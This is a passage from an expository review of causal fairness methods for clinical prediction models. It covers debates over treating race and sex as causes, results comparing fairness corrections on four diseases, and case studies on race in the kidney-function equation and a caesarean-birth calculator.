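Even with perfect records, researchers would still disagree about whether race and sex can be treated as causes. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation", and researchers cannot assign race at random as they can a drug. Many researchers reply that a cause need not be something an experimenter can change in practice. Critics of causal fairness answer that it may be unclear even in principle what changing a person's race or sex would mean.

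*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs this criticism at modularity, the assumption that an analyst can alter one arrow in a causal graph and leave the others as they were. In the paper's example, attending Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, it would make little sense to assume that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged.

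Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same is true of sex. In the Berkeley admissions example, the causal graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But in their view, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in society, and sex cannot cause a part of itself. This objection is most damaging to the division into direct and indirect effects, which requires changing a person's sex while holding its supposed effects constant. They would instead have researchers diagram what makes up a social category and then debate which uses of it are wrong.

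Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that whether one can meaningfully imagine changing a person's race depends on what race is. If race is an inherited biological category, one can imagine changing it in one person, but they consider this view scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position created by history and power, it is unclear what it would mean to change one person's position while leaving that history in place.

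Their second objection is that an analyst must choose among many imaginary worlds. To judge whether a university would have admitted a Latina applicant named Nora if she were not Latina, the analyst must decide whether the imagined Nora grew up in the same neighbourhood and went to the same school. Different choices can give different answers, and data do not show which is right. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not reject every use of counterfactuals, but they ask developers to state which view of race they hold, what they keep constant and why.

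Clinicians have raised a related objection. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) says that changing only a patient's sex creates a "phantom" who is a poor comparison, because men and women differ biologically. The criticism is fair for a test that changes only one entry in the record. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, also changes everything that sex affects, which avoids the phantom but requires knowing what sex affects.

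Several researchers have proposed causal questions that do not require changing a person's race as a whole. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can vary separately. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue and measure the response, or study how a changeable element affects people within one racial group. Pepinsky endorses this approach in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), but suspects that such studies change the conditions in which people encounter race rather than race itself.

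*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) studies perceived race instead. For example, researchers can give clinicians identical descriptions of invented patients and randomly vary the stated race. Studying perceived race also settles the timing, because everything that happened before the clinician learned the patient's race counts as background. The method suits studies of discrimination by clinicians, but it cannot measure disadvantages that made patients ill before they arrived. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not all perceive race the same way either. This matters less in an experiment, because the researchers choose the exact words or photograph to vary.

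Researchers can also ask what would happen if a mediator changed. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that their approach gives regressions on race a causal meaning without imagining that anyone's race changes. In the example with the missing mediator, the gap would fall from 8 points to zero if people in Group 2 were as likely as people in Group 1 to have a regular doctor. Calculating this still requires data on who has a doctor and on anything that confounds the effect of having one, but a health service could make this change.

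Part of the dispute does not arise for a prediction model, because measuring the direct effect of recorded race on a prediction requires no theory of race. If the model uses recorded race as an input, an analyst can change it for one patient, leave the other inputs alone and run the model again. The difference between the two predictions is the direct effect for that patient. This test cannot detect effects that run through other inputs, so it always gives zero for a model that does not use race.

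### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that enforcing most causal criteria would usually lead to bad decisions, even if an analyst could calculate every causal effect correctly. The resulting policies are usually "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every stakeholder would prefer a particular alternative available within the same budget.

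The admission model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose its formula gives patients' true risks, and a hospital has a limited number of places in a programme that prevents admissions. A Group 2 patient's risk is 13 percentage points higher than that of a Group 1 patient of the same age and background. A counterfactually fair policy must ignore those 13 points, so it might accept Group 1 patients with risks above 20% but Group 2 patients only with risks above 33%. If the programme helps high-risk patients most, moving a place from a Group 1 patient with a 21% risk to a Group 2 patient with a 32% risk would prevent more admissions and serve more people in Group 2. A manager would prefer this change whether they cared only about preventing admissions or also wanted to give priority to Group 2.

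Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants, among whom one racial group had fewer educational opportunities. For each causal criterion they tested, they calculated the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test score. In the simulation, an applicant with any given score could have had any other score if they had belonged to the other group. The criterion requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across those possible scores. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if every score in the other group carries the same chance. The same reasoning then applies to the other group,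 so all applicants must have an equal chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by score.

The lottery result does not hold if group changes everyone's score by the same amount. This is true of the admission model, where belonging to Group 2 adds exactly 1.5 to severity. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unusual. If the effect varied unpredictably between patients, a counterfactually fair programme might have to ignore severity and select by age alone.

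Their more general theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, the counterfactual version of equalised odds, and principal fairness, which requires equal treatment rates among people who would respond to a decision in the same way. The theorem applies to "almost every" distribution of patients, meaning that any exception requires an exact coincidence. For example, once the budget and one part of counterfactual equalised odds have fixed each group's threshold, the other part can hold only by chance.

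The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on who would benefit and on how to rank people within each group, though they may disagree about how much priority a group deserves. It also assumes that expected benefits vary smoothly, so exceptions are more likely when doctors have only a few broad categories to work with. The theorem applies to exact fairness and does not show how much better the alternative is, so the loss could be small. Counterfactual predictive parity, which compares the people whom a policy turns down, is less demanding, and an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it.

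The theorem assumes that patients judge policies only by their consequences, but some may think it wrong for race to affect care through a certain pathway, even if it leads to better outcomes. Label bias is also a problem, because if a hospital measures benefit by future cost, as in the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the policy that looks better to everyone may neglect the patients with the greatest need.

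The result is not a reason to prefer statistical criteria, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordinary equalised odds. Corbett-Davies and Goel had already argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that equalising error rates can harm every group.

Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest estimating what each policy would do and choosing the one with the best results, counting any priority for a disadvantaged group as part of the benefit. This still requires causal knowledge, but of the effects of treatment rather than race. They acknowledge that treatment effects and people's preferences are both hard to measure.

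*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts their criticism and proposes a different causal metric. In the college example, it compares each group's graduation rate under the admissions algorithm with the rate the group would have if the college did not exist. Many efficient policies can satisfy this metric, so a decision-maker who requires fairness can still choose among them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues similarly calculated each group's net benefit with and without a diabetes programme.

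### Working with doubtful assumptions

If developers group variables, as Kashyap and colleagues do with the standard fairness model, they don't need to draw a separate causal graph for each disease. However, grouping cannot make up for a variable that nobody recorded.

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the analyst suspects that access to a regular doctor explains the 8-point gap. If lacking a doctor raises risk by r points, and the share of people without one is higher in Group 2 by d, the direct effect is 8 − r × d. If surveys suggest that r is between 10 and 20 points and d is between 20% and 40%, the direct effect is between 0 and 6 points, so it is smaller than the full gap and may be zero.

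The dementia study used a standard summary of this kind, the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

If a mediator appears to multiply the risk of dementia by 1.2, the E-value is 1.69. A hidden confounder could explain the whole effect if its associations with the mediator and with dementia both had risk ratios of about 1.69, but not if both were weaker. Deciding whether such a confounder is plausible requires medical judgement, and the E-value does not account for selection bias or errors elsewhere in the graph.

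Bounds give the full range of answers that the data allow. In the clinic example, the half of Group 2 that never reaches care could have any risk from 0% to 100%, so the risk in the whole group lies between 5% and 55%, which is too wide a range to be useful. If doctors are confident that the missing people have between one and three times the risk of the recorded people, the range narrows to between 10% and 20%. This range includes the true value, 15%, but the data cannot confirm the doctors' assumption.

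An analyst can also repeat the calculation with several plausible graphs. Suppose the records do show who has a regular doctor, but experts disagree about whether group membership causes the difference in access or is only associated with it, perhaps through region. The direct effect is zero in both graphs, so the hospital could rule out a direct effect without settling the disagreement. But it could not tell whether a model that predicts the 8-point gap is counterfactually fair, because the gap is an indirect effect in one graph and a spurious effect in the other.

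## Correcting a model along causal pathways: methods and measured results

A developer who considers a pathway from the sensitive attribute to the prediction unfair can try to close it by restricting the model's inputs, penalising the unwanted effect during training, averaging the effect out of the predictions, or training the model on generated patient data. Few researchers have tried these methods on health data. All 35 studies in the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues measured fairness by comparing groups.

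### Using only unaffected inputs

The most direct way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to delete every variable that the sensitive attribute affects and train the model on the rest. Few clinical variables would remain, since race and sex can affect even which tests doctors order. Kashyap and colleagues therefore consider this method infeasible for health records.

When the attribute affects a variable, a developer can subtract that effect and keep the rest of the variable, as with severity in the invented model of emergency admissions. With hundreds of clinical variables, this takes hundreds of equations, all of which must be correct.

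### Penalising an effect during training

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, keep all the inputs and train the model to minimise

loss + λ × [(DE − DE\*)² + (IE − IE\*)² + (SE₁ − SE₁\*)² + (SE₂ − SE₂\*)²]

DE and IE are the direct and indirect effects of group on the predictions, and SE₁ and SE₂ are the spurious effects for the two groups. The starred values are targets, which are 0 for an unfair pathway. For an acceptable pathway, the target is the effect of group on the actual outcome, which stops the model from exaggerating a real difference.

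To choose λ, the developer trains a model with a value in the middle of the candidate range and tests on separate data whether any effect differs significantly from its target. The developer raises λ if any effect does and lowers it otherwise, repeating the process until the range is narrow. If the test data include few patients, even a large remaining effect may not be statistically significant, in which case the developer will end up with a λ that is too small.

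The penalty has a separate term for each effect because a single limit on the total gap can create new unfairness. *Fair Clustering* (Bayer, Plečko and colleagues, 2023) proves this for algorithms that sort people into clusters. In the admission model, 9 percentage points of the gap run through severity and 1 point comes from age. A developer could leave those 10 points alone and still bring the total gap to zero by subtracting 10 points from the predicted risk of everyone in Group 2.

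Separate penalties on the direct and indirect effects can also rule out a useful correction. A model that corrects the pulse oximeter's error in Group 2 is counterfactually fair, because the direct effect of group cancels its indirect effect through the faulty reading. A penalty on the direct effect would push the model away from this correction.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on which pathway is removed. Suppose the two groups in the admission example are equal in size. A model that drops the direct term and adjusts its constant misstates each patient's risk by 2 points. A model that also drops severity loses much more accuracy, because it can no longer tell sicker patients from healthier ones within each group. In US census data on salaries, Plečko and Bareinboim likewise found that removing the indirect effect of sex increased prediction error most, while removing the direct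 effect reduced the pay gap most for each unit of added error. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou had earlier penalised only the direct effect, in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization* (2020), and lost little performance on census and credit data. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) also states that removing direct effects often reduces accuracy only slightly.

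A model may not need retraining to satisfy a path-specific constraint. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) derive formulas that adjust the best unconstrained prediction to meet the constraint, and test them in simulations.

### Averaging over a fairer distribution

In 2019 Razieh Nabi and colleagues proposed a method that Kashyap and colleagues call causally fair resampling. The developer estimates how group, mediators and outcome are related in the data, then adjusts those estimates until the unfair effect is close to zero. To predict a patient's risk, the model averages over the adjusted distribution of group and mediators.

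A simplified case shows how averaging over group removes a direct effect. The woman in the admission example has a risk of 34% as a member of Group 2, and would have a risk of 30% in Group 1 with the same severity. If the groups are equal in size, the model gives her and anyone else of her age and severity the average, 32%. Removing the effect through severity in the same way would mean averaging over severity too, which would discard much of the information that distinguishes one patient from another.

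### Training on generated patients

The fourth method gives each patient an artificial counterpart from another group. Pfohl and colleagues tried it in 2019 with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the record from them. They assumed a causal graph in which a patient's hidden background and sensitive attribute produce the record and the outcome. The network infers the background from the real record, and the researchers then change the attribute and generate a new record and outcome.

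They trained the prediction model to minimise

loss on real patients + λ₁ × loss on generated patients + λ₂ × (difference in log-odds)²

The last term compares the predictions for a patient and their counterpart, but only when both have the same outcome. It therefore enforces individual equalised counterfactual odds, the criterion the researchers had proposed.

The data covered 129,633 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford, of whom 20% stayed for a week or more and 2.3% died in hospital. When race was the sensitive attribute, the AUROC for predicting a long stay fell only from 0.851 to about 0.844, however strong the penalty. For predicting death, it fell from 0.893 to 0.800 at the two strongest settings. It was already down to 0.859 with λ₂ set to zero, so much of that loss had causes other than the penalty. The generated patients may not have resembled real ones closely enough, and this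 model, unlike the original, did not use race as an input.

Without the penalty, the model gave Black patients a higher probability of a long stay than their counterparts in other groups who had the same outcome. The penalty removed nearly all of this difference. But Pfohl and colleagues measured the difference with the same network that had generated the counterparts. A different network could fit the records equally well and generate different counterparts, and the model might then look unfair. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that their counterfactuals are identifiable.

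*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) keeps the same two stages and tries to improve the generated data. It still requires the user to supply a causal graph.

### A comparison on four diseases

The January 2026 study by Kashyap and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of causal, statistical and simple corrections on health data. They used the records of about 5.3 million patients at a large urban academic medical centre to predict heart attacks in people with heart disease, lupus in people with a possible symptom of it or a prescription for such a symptom, and type 2 diabetes in people at risk of it. They also used the claims of 25 million people in 11 US states who were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to predict schizophrenia after a first diagnosis of psychosis. The sensitive attribute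 was sex for heart attack and lupus, and race (Black or White) for diabetes and schizophrenia.

The researchers grouped the variables with the standard fairness model and treated the clinical record as the mediator. For the first three diseases, a foundation model, a large network trained on patients' histories, converted the record into 768 numbers. A logistic regression then predicted the disease from these numbers, the demographic variables and the frequency of health care visits. The schizophrenia model was a separate neural network that used 1,570 clinical features.

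The researchers estimated the effects with a doubly robust method, which combines two kinds of model so that an error in one need not spoil the result. In its simplest form, the estimate of the average outcome if everyone belonged to group x is the average over all patients of

m(x, Z) + [I/e(x, Z)] × [Y − m(x, Z)]

Here m is the predicted outcome for a patient with confounders Z in group x, e is the estimated probability that a patient with confounders Z belongs to group x, and I is 1 for patients in group x and 0 otherwise. If m is correct, its errors average to zero, so e does not have to be correct. If e is correct, the weighted errors cancel any bias in m. Estimating direct and indirect effects requires further models of this kind that include the mediators.

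Even this method was inaccurate with many mediators. Kashyap and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew the true effects, and reported large errors with 500 or more features. With 750 features and 10,000 patients, the estimates were off by an average of 79% for the direct effect and 124% for the indirect effect. With 100,000 patients, the errors were still 32% and 53%. The errors did not rise steadily as the number of features increased from 750 to 1,750.

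The best remedy was to estimate the effects from only the features that mattered most for predicting the outcome. The researchers identified these by shuffling each feature's values among patients and measuring how much the predictions got worse. Keeping the top fifth of features reduced the errors to 11% and 18% in the setting with 750 features and 100,000 patients. It helped in four of the five simulated settings, but roughly tripled both errors in the one with 1,250 features and the same number of patients. With real data the true effects are unknown, so a hospital could not tell whether the remedy had helped.

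### Effects in the data and in the models

The table shows estimated effects in percentage points. Effects in the data are on the share of patients diagnosed, and effects in the uncorrected (baseline) model are on the share flagged. A positive direct effect means more diagnoses or flags for men or for Black patients. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Disease | Direct: data | Direct: model | Indirect: data | Indirect: model | Spurious: data | Spurious: model |
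|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3\* | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0\* | −1.2 | 0.0\* | −0.2 |
| Diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5\* | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3\* |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5\* | −1.6 | −6.9 |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without regard to fairness unpredictably add unfairness. Comparing the gap in flags with the gap in diagnoses overstates this, because flags are much more common than diagnoses of a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects 1% of women and 2% of men. A perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk of either 0.5% or 3%, and 20% of women and 60% of men get the higher risk. If doctors flag everyone at the higher risk, a 1-point gap in disease becomes a 40-point gap in flags, even though every predicted risk is correct.

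A change of scale alone would tend to enlarge all the effects. But for schizophrenia, the direct effect grew from 1.8 to 12.0 points while the indirect effect stayed about the same, so the schizophrenia model probably relied on race more than the diagnoses justified.

### What the corrections achieved

The researchers compared the methods above with several simpler ones. "Low-difference" selection removes the features that differ most between the groups. "Greedy" selection weighs each feature's value for prediction against how much it differs between the groups. Two methods came from the statistical literature: a penalty for violating equalised odds, and "fair representations", which recode the inputs to hide the sensitive attribute. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC, with the remaining direct and indirect effects in brackets, in percentage points.

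| Correction | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.812 (7.3, 15.3) | 0.625 (−3.8, −1.2) | 0.723 (3.3, 5.9) | 0.759 (12.0, 1.5) |
| Race and sex left out | 0.814 (5.8, 14.9) | 0.726 (−8.9, 1.0) | 0.722 (4.7, 4.9) | 0.756 (1.4, 3.7) |
| Causally fair resampling | 0.808 (0.7, 10.7) | 0.699 (−2.2, −0.8) | 0.743 (2.0, 4.1) | 0.732 (0.8, −1.0) |
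| Penalty on direct effect | 0.674 (−2.8, 0.5) | 0.511 (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.675 (0.1, −0.5) | 0.752 (−0.2, −2.7) |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.663 (−3.2, 2.9) | 0.654 (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.689 (−1.1, 0.9) | 0.739 (−0.3, 5.5) |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 (−0.5, 7.4) | 0.577 (−0.7, −0.8) | 0.682 (−1.0, 1.8) | 0.758 (−0.4, 4.0) |
| Low-difference selection | 0.695 (−0.6, 2.7) | 0.680 (−0.9, −0.8) | 0.641 (0.0, 1.4) | 0.698 (0.7, 1.5) |
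| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.479 (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.618 (0.2, −0.1) | 0.492 (0.2, −0.1) | 0.431 (−0.9, 1.2) |
| Fair representations | 0.501 (0.0, 0.0) | 0.500 (0.0, 0.0) | 0.500 (0.0, 0.0) | 0.515 (0.4, 1.2) |

The result was most encouraging for schizophrenia, where greedy selection removed the direct effect and left the AUROC at 0.758, against 0.759 for the baseline. Leaving out race and sex did nearly as well. Neither method reduced the spurious effect much, and it stayed above 6 points in size. Reducing one effect can also increase another. A penalty on the spurious effect alone reduced it from 6.9 to 5.4 points but raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 19.4.

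For heart attack, resampling removed the direct effect with almost no loss of AUROC but left an indirect effect of 10.7 points. Reducing the indirect effect further lowered the AUROC more. Greedy selection brought the effect down to 7.4 points with an AUROC of 0.757, and low-difference selection brought it down to 2.7 points with an AUROC of 0.695. The results for these two diseases support the view that direct effects can be removed with little loss of AUROC, but the penalty on the direct effect reduced the AUROC for heart attack to 0.674, so the loss also depends on the method.

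For diabetes, the best model that removed both effects had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model. An effect counts as removed here if its 95% interval includes zero, which is a lenient standard. The interval for the remaining direct effect ran from −2.9 to 3.5 points, so it also includes the baseline effect of 3.3. For schizophrenia, the interval after greedy selection ran from −1.7 to 2.8 points, far below the original effect of 12.0.

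The lupus results are too unstable to rank the methods. The baseline's AUROC could plausibly lie between 0.57 and 0.68, and leaving out sex and race appeared to raise it by 0.10.

No method was best for all four diseases, and simple feature selection sometimes outperformed methods designed to remove causal effects. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that selection works because clinical features overlap, so a model that loses the features that differ most between groups can still learn about a patient's health from the others.

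The study also reports a calibration figure for each model. If this is the usual average difference between predicted risk and observed frequency, the baseline risks for heart attack, lupus and diabetes were off by 25 to 39 percentage points, and resampling reduced the error to less than 2. A doctor who uses a fixed risk threshold might care more about this improvement than about any change in AUROC.

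### The case against statistical penalties

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the statistical methods cannot maintain reasonable performance. Most of their results fit this, since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. But for lupus, the equalised-odds penalty removed the direct effect while lowering the AUROC only from 0.625 at baseline to 0.618. The other results for this penalty may reflect how the researchers chose its strength. They tried different strengths and kept the model that best balanced prediction loss and causal effects. A weaker penalty would have left the model closer to the baseline. The AUROC of 0.431 for schizophrenia means that the model ranked patients worse than chance, which equalised odds does not require.

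*Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, a study of heart failure, found much smaller losses. Before correction, the share of cases missed among Black patients was 0.78 times the share among White patients for one type of heart failure. For another type, the share missed among Hispanic patients was 1.22 times the share among White patients. Three statistical corrections, including adversarial training, reduced these differences and only slightly lowered the C statistic, a measure of ranking closely related to the AUROC. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the heart failure study started with modest gaps and measured error rates instead of causal effects. It does show that statistical corrections don't always badly damage a clinical model's performance.

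### A direct effect that should not exist

Some of the direct effects reported by Kashyap and colleagues cannot be truly direct. The models without race or sex as inputs still had direct effects of 5.8 points for heart attack, −8.9 for lupus and 4.7 for diabetes, and all three intervals exclude zero. A model that does not receive a patient's sex can respond to it only through other inputs, so the direct effect must be zero if the analyst counts all the affected inputs as mediators. Bayer and colleagues prove this for clustering.

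The most likely explanation is that the researchers estimated the effects from a selected subset of features, while the models used all 768 numbers from the clinical record. Any influence of sex through the omitted numbers then looks direct. Suppose a model without sex as an input uses two features, and sex changes the share of patients flagged by 5 percentage points through each. The true direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 10, but an analyst who sees only one of the features will report a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 5. This is the missing-mediator problem, although here the researchers had the mediator and left it out. They also chose the features that best predicted the diagnosis, and a model may respond to others as well.

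The 95% intervals reflect only chance variation, so they do not show this error, which comes from what the analyst left out. The same error probably affects the baseline models, so their direct effects for these three diseases are doubtful too. An analyst could avoid the problem by changing only the recorded sex or race in a baseline model's inputs and counting how many flags change.

The schizophrenia result is better supported. Leaving out race and sex reduced the direct effect from 12.0 to 1.4 points, and the interval around 1.4 includes zero. One would expect this if the baseline model had used race directly.

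### The sign of the indirect effect

Like Plečko and Bareinboim, Kashyap and colleagues define the indirect effect in the reverse direction, so a positive value means that records typical of women, or of White patients, lead to more diagnoses. They interpret the results for lupus, diabetes and schizophrenia this way, but for heart attack they take a positive value to mean that records typical of men lead to more diagnoses.

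The numbers fit the heart attack interpretation. By the definition, the total effect is the direct effect minus the indirect effect, which would be 7.3 − 15.3 = −8.0 points, and the model would tend to flag women more often than men. But the study's tables add the two effects to get 22.6 points, and the model's predictions are positively correlated with being male. In the diabetes results after resampling, the definition would also give a negative total, 2.0 − 4.1 = −2.1 points, yet Black patients were slightly more likely than others to be flagged. The reported indirect effects therefore seem to have the opposite sign from the one in the definition.

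If so, the interpretations for the other three diseases should be reversed. The diabetes model would give higher risks to patients whose records resemble those of Black patients. Diabetes is more common among Black Americans, so some of that effect may reflect real need, and removing it could do harm. In the data, the estimated total effect of being Black on diagnosis was an increase of 1.9 points. In the model with a penalty on all effects, being Black was slightly negatively correlated with being flagged. Kashyap and colleagues judged their models mainly by AUROC and causal effects, which do not show whether such a model would miss more cases of diabetes among Black patients.

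### Other tests on health data

Generated data have had mixed results since 2019. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) used chest X-rays to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that, in most of their tests, the condition was much more common in women than in men, then added artificial images to restore the balance. One image generator changed only the chosen variable, such as whether the patient had the condition. A second also changed other variables according to their statistical associations, and a third changed the chosen variable and only the variables it affects in a causal graph.

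Averaged over all the tests, the AUROC was 0.789 without artificial images. With newly generated images, it was 0.807 for the first generator, 0.822 for the second and 0.823 for the third. The three performed about equally when every training image had complete labels. The researchers also tested models on X-rays from another database and measured the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served age groups. It was 0.087 without artificial images, 0.055 with the first generator, 0.070 with the second and 0.052 with the third. The second generator narrowed the gap least because healthy patients in the data were younger on average, so when it altered an image to make a patient look healthy, it also tended to make them look younger.

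Only the causal generator did well on both measures, but its advantage depends on the graph. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the graph's arrows in a separate test on images of coloured digits, it did no better than the worse of the other two.

Extra data without a causal model helped less in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a study of deaths from heart failure. Augmentation did not consistently raise the AUROC within racial and ethnic groups, and sometimes lowered it. Giving some patients more weight, or duplicating their records, raised the true positive rate by up to 3 points in some groups at a fixed threshold of 50%. The gain disappeared when the researchers chose thresholds for accuracy.

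Some studies use causal terms for tests that are not causal. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* reports an analysis of counterfactual fairness in an emergency department, but it compares the model's accuracy before and after changing patients' recorded categories. Accuracy can stay the same even if many predictions change. For example, a model could be right about 80% of patients both times and still reverse its prediction for 40% of them, if it was wrong about an entirely different 20% each time.

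The choice of graph can determine the direction of a correction. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used two causal graphs to estimate the effect of sex on death in 299 people with heart failure. They drew one graph with a medical expert's help and used an algorithm to infer the other from the data. The algorithm found only 7 of the expert graph's 27 links. Its graph also led the researchers to reclassify as confounders all the mediators except ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps.

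The direct effect of sex was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with the algorithm's, and the indirect effect changed from −4.5 to +5.0. None of these estimates is reliable, since the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39 points with the expert's graph. But a developer who relied on them and penalised the direct effect would shift one sex's predicted risk relative to the other's in opposite directions, depending on which graph they used.

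## Keeping or removing race as a predictor

Statistical and causal criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model should use a patient's race. Suppose that among patients with a certain medical record, Black patients have a 12% risk of a disease, White patients have an 8% risk, and half of the patients are Black. A model that uses race predicts 12% and 8%, so it is calibrated in both groups, while a model without race predicts 10% for everyone. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds 11%, Black patients assessed with the second model miss a treatment that would benefit them. Calibration within groups is therefore a reason to include race.

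A ban on direct effects favours leaving race out, so that two patients with the same record get the same prediction. A developer who also considers some indirect effects unfair may have to do more. Suppose the model uses neighbourhood, which does not affect the risk, and that among patients with the same record, 90% are Black in one area and 10% in another. A model retrained without race would predict 11.6% in the first area and 8.4% in the second, so most of the difference between Black patients and others would return. To remove it, the developer could drop neighbourhood too. In other cases the developer has to add race, for example to correct for a pulse oximeter that reads too high in one group.

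KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more institutions and medical specialties are giving up tools that use race. Researchers have measured what followed in two prominent cases, kidney disease and childbirth.

### The kidney function equation

Doctors assess kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. GFR is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. In 1999, researchers modified the equation used for these estimates to give Black patients a higher GFR than other patients with the same creatinine level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the change to a false theory about creatinine and to studies with few Black patients.

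The adjustment affected access to transplants. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls below 20. If the race term raised estimates by 15%, a blood test that gave a White patient an estimate of 19 would give a Black patient about 22, and the Black patient couldn't start accumulating waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

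Whether this was an error depends on which estimate was closer to the patient's actual GFR. In their review of racial bias in health algorithms, Coots and colleagues say that the equations with race were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that researchers had included race for that reason. Many hospitals later dropped race by reporting the "White/other" result for everyone, which typically underestimated Black patients' kidney function. The estimate also guides diagnosis and drug treatment, so one that is too low can lead to overtreatment. Coots and colleagues would rather policymakers debate transplant priority openly than adjust it by using a less accurate equation.

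In 2020, two US kidney organisations set up a task force to find a replacement for the kidney function equation that included race. It reviewed more than 20 approaches (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024, *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). The task force recommended a new creatinine equation without race and wider testing of cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Coots and colleagues report that race-free estimates using cystatin C are approximately calibrated. A better measurement can therefore resolve the conflict between calibration and a ban on direct effects. However, transplant programmes had to adopt an equation that uses creatinine on 27 July 2022 (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Elsewhere, health systems have adopted the new equations unevenly (McGovern, 2026, *From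 Equation to Equity*).

The 2022 rule did not help Black patients who were already on the waiting list. In 2023, the national transplant network (OPTN) therefore required programmes to identify these patients and apply for the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. This remedy relies on a counterfactual, but it avoids the dispute over what changing a person's race would mean, because staff only recalculate old test results without the race term. Programmes must also know each patient's race, because OPTN offers the correction only to Black candidates.

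Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy using data on 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. As HealthDay (2026) reports, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025, a median of 1.7 years each. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The change among other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. If the supply of kidneys had stayed fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others, a decrease small enough that it might have gone undetected.

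According to Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, transplant centres have applied the correction inconsistently, and patients still face other barriers to early kidney care. A developer who considers those barriers unfair would not be satisfied with a race-free equation.

### The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

Women who have had a caesarean can plan another or attempt a vaginal birth. A successful vaginal birth usually means a faster recovery and fewer complications, but a failed attempt ends in an unplanned caesarean. In 2007, a US research network published a calculator that estimated the chance of success from age, body mass index, birth history, the reason for the earlier caesarean, and race and ethnicity. Black and Hispanic women received lower estimates than White women with the same values for the other predictors.

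*Automating Racism* reports that among women with scores below 60%, those who attempted a vaginal birth had twice the rate of complications of those who scheduled a caesarean. A doctor who used 60% as a threshold would have advised some Black women against attempting a vaginal birth, but not White women with the same history. The UCSF Bixby Center says there is evidence that some clinicians used the calculator to steer Black and Latina patients towards caesareans.

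The lower scores matched a real difference in outcomes, which Chakradeo and colleagues attribute to factors such as income, education and insurance. Calibration within groups would therefore favour keeping race. A causal analyst would ask whether a disadvantage that society created should count against a woman who wants to attempt a vaginal birth. The answer isn't obvious, because if her chance of success really is lower, hiding this from her could expose her to a riskier birth.

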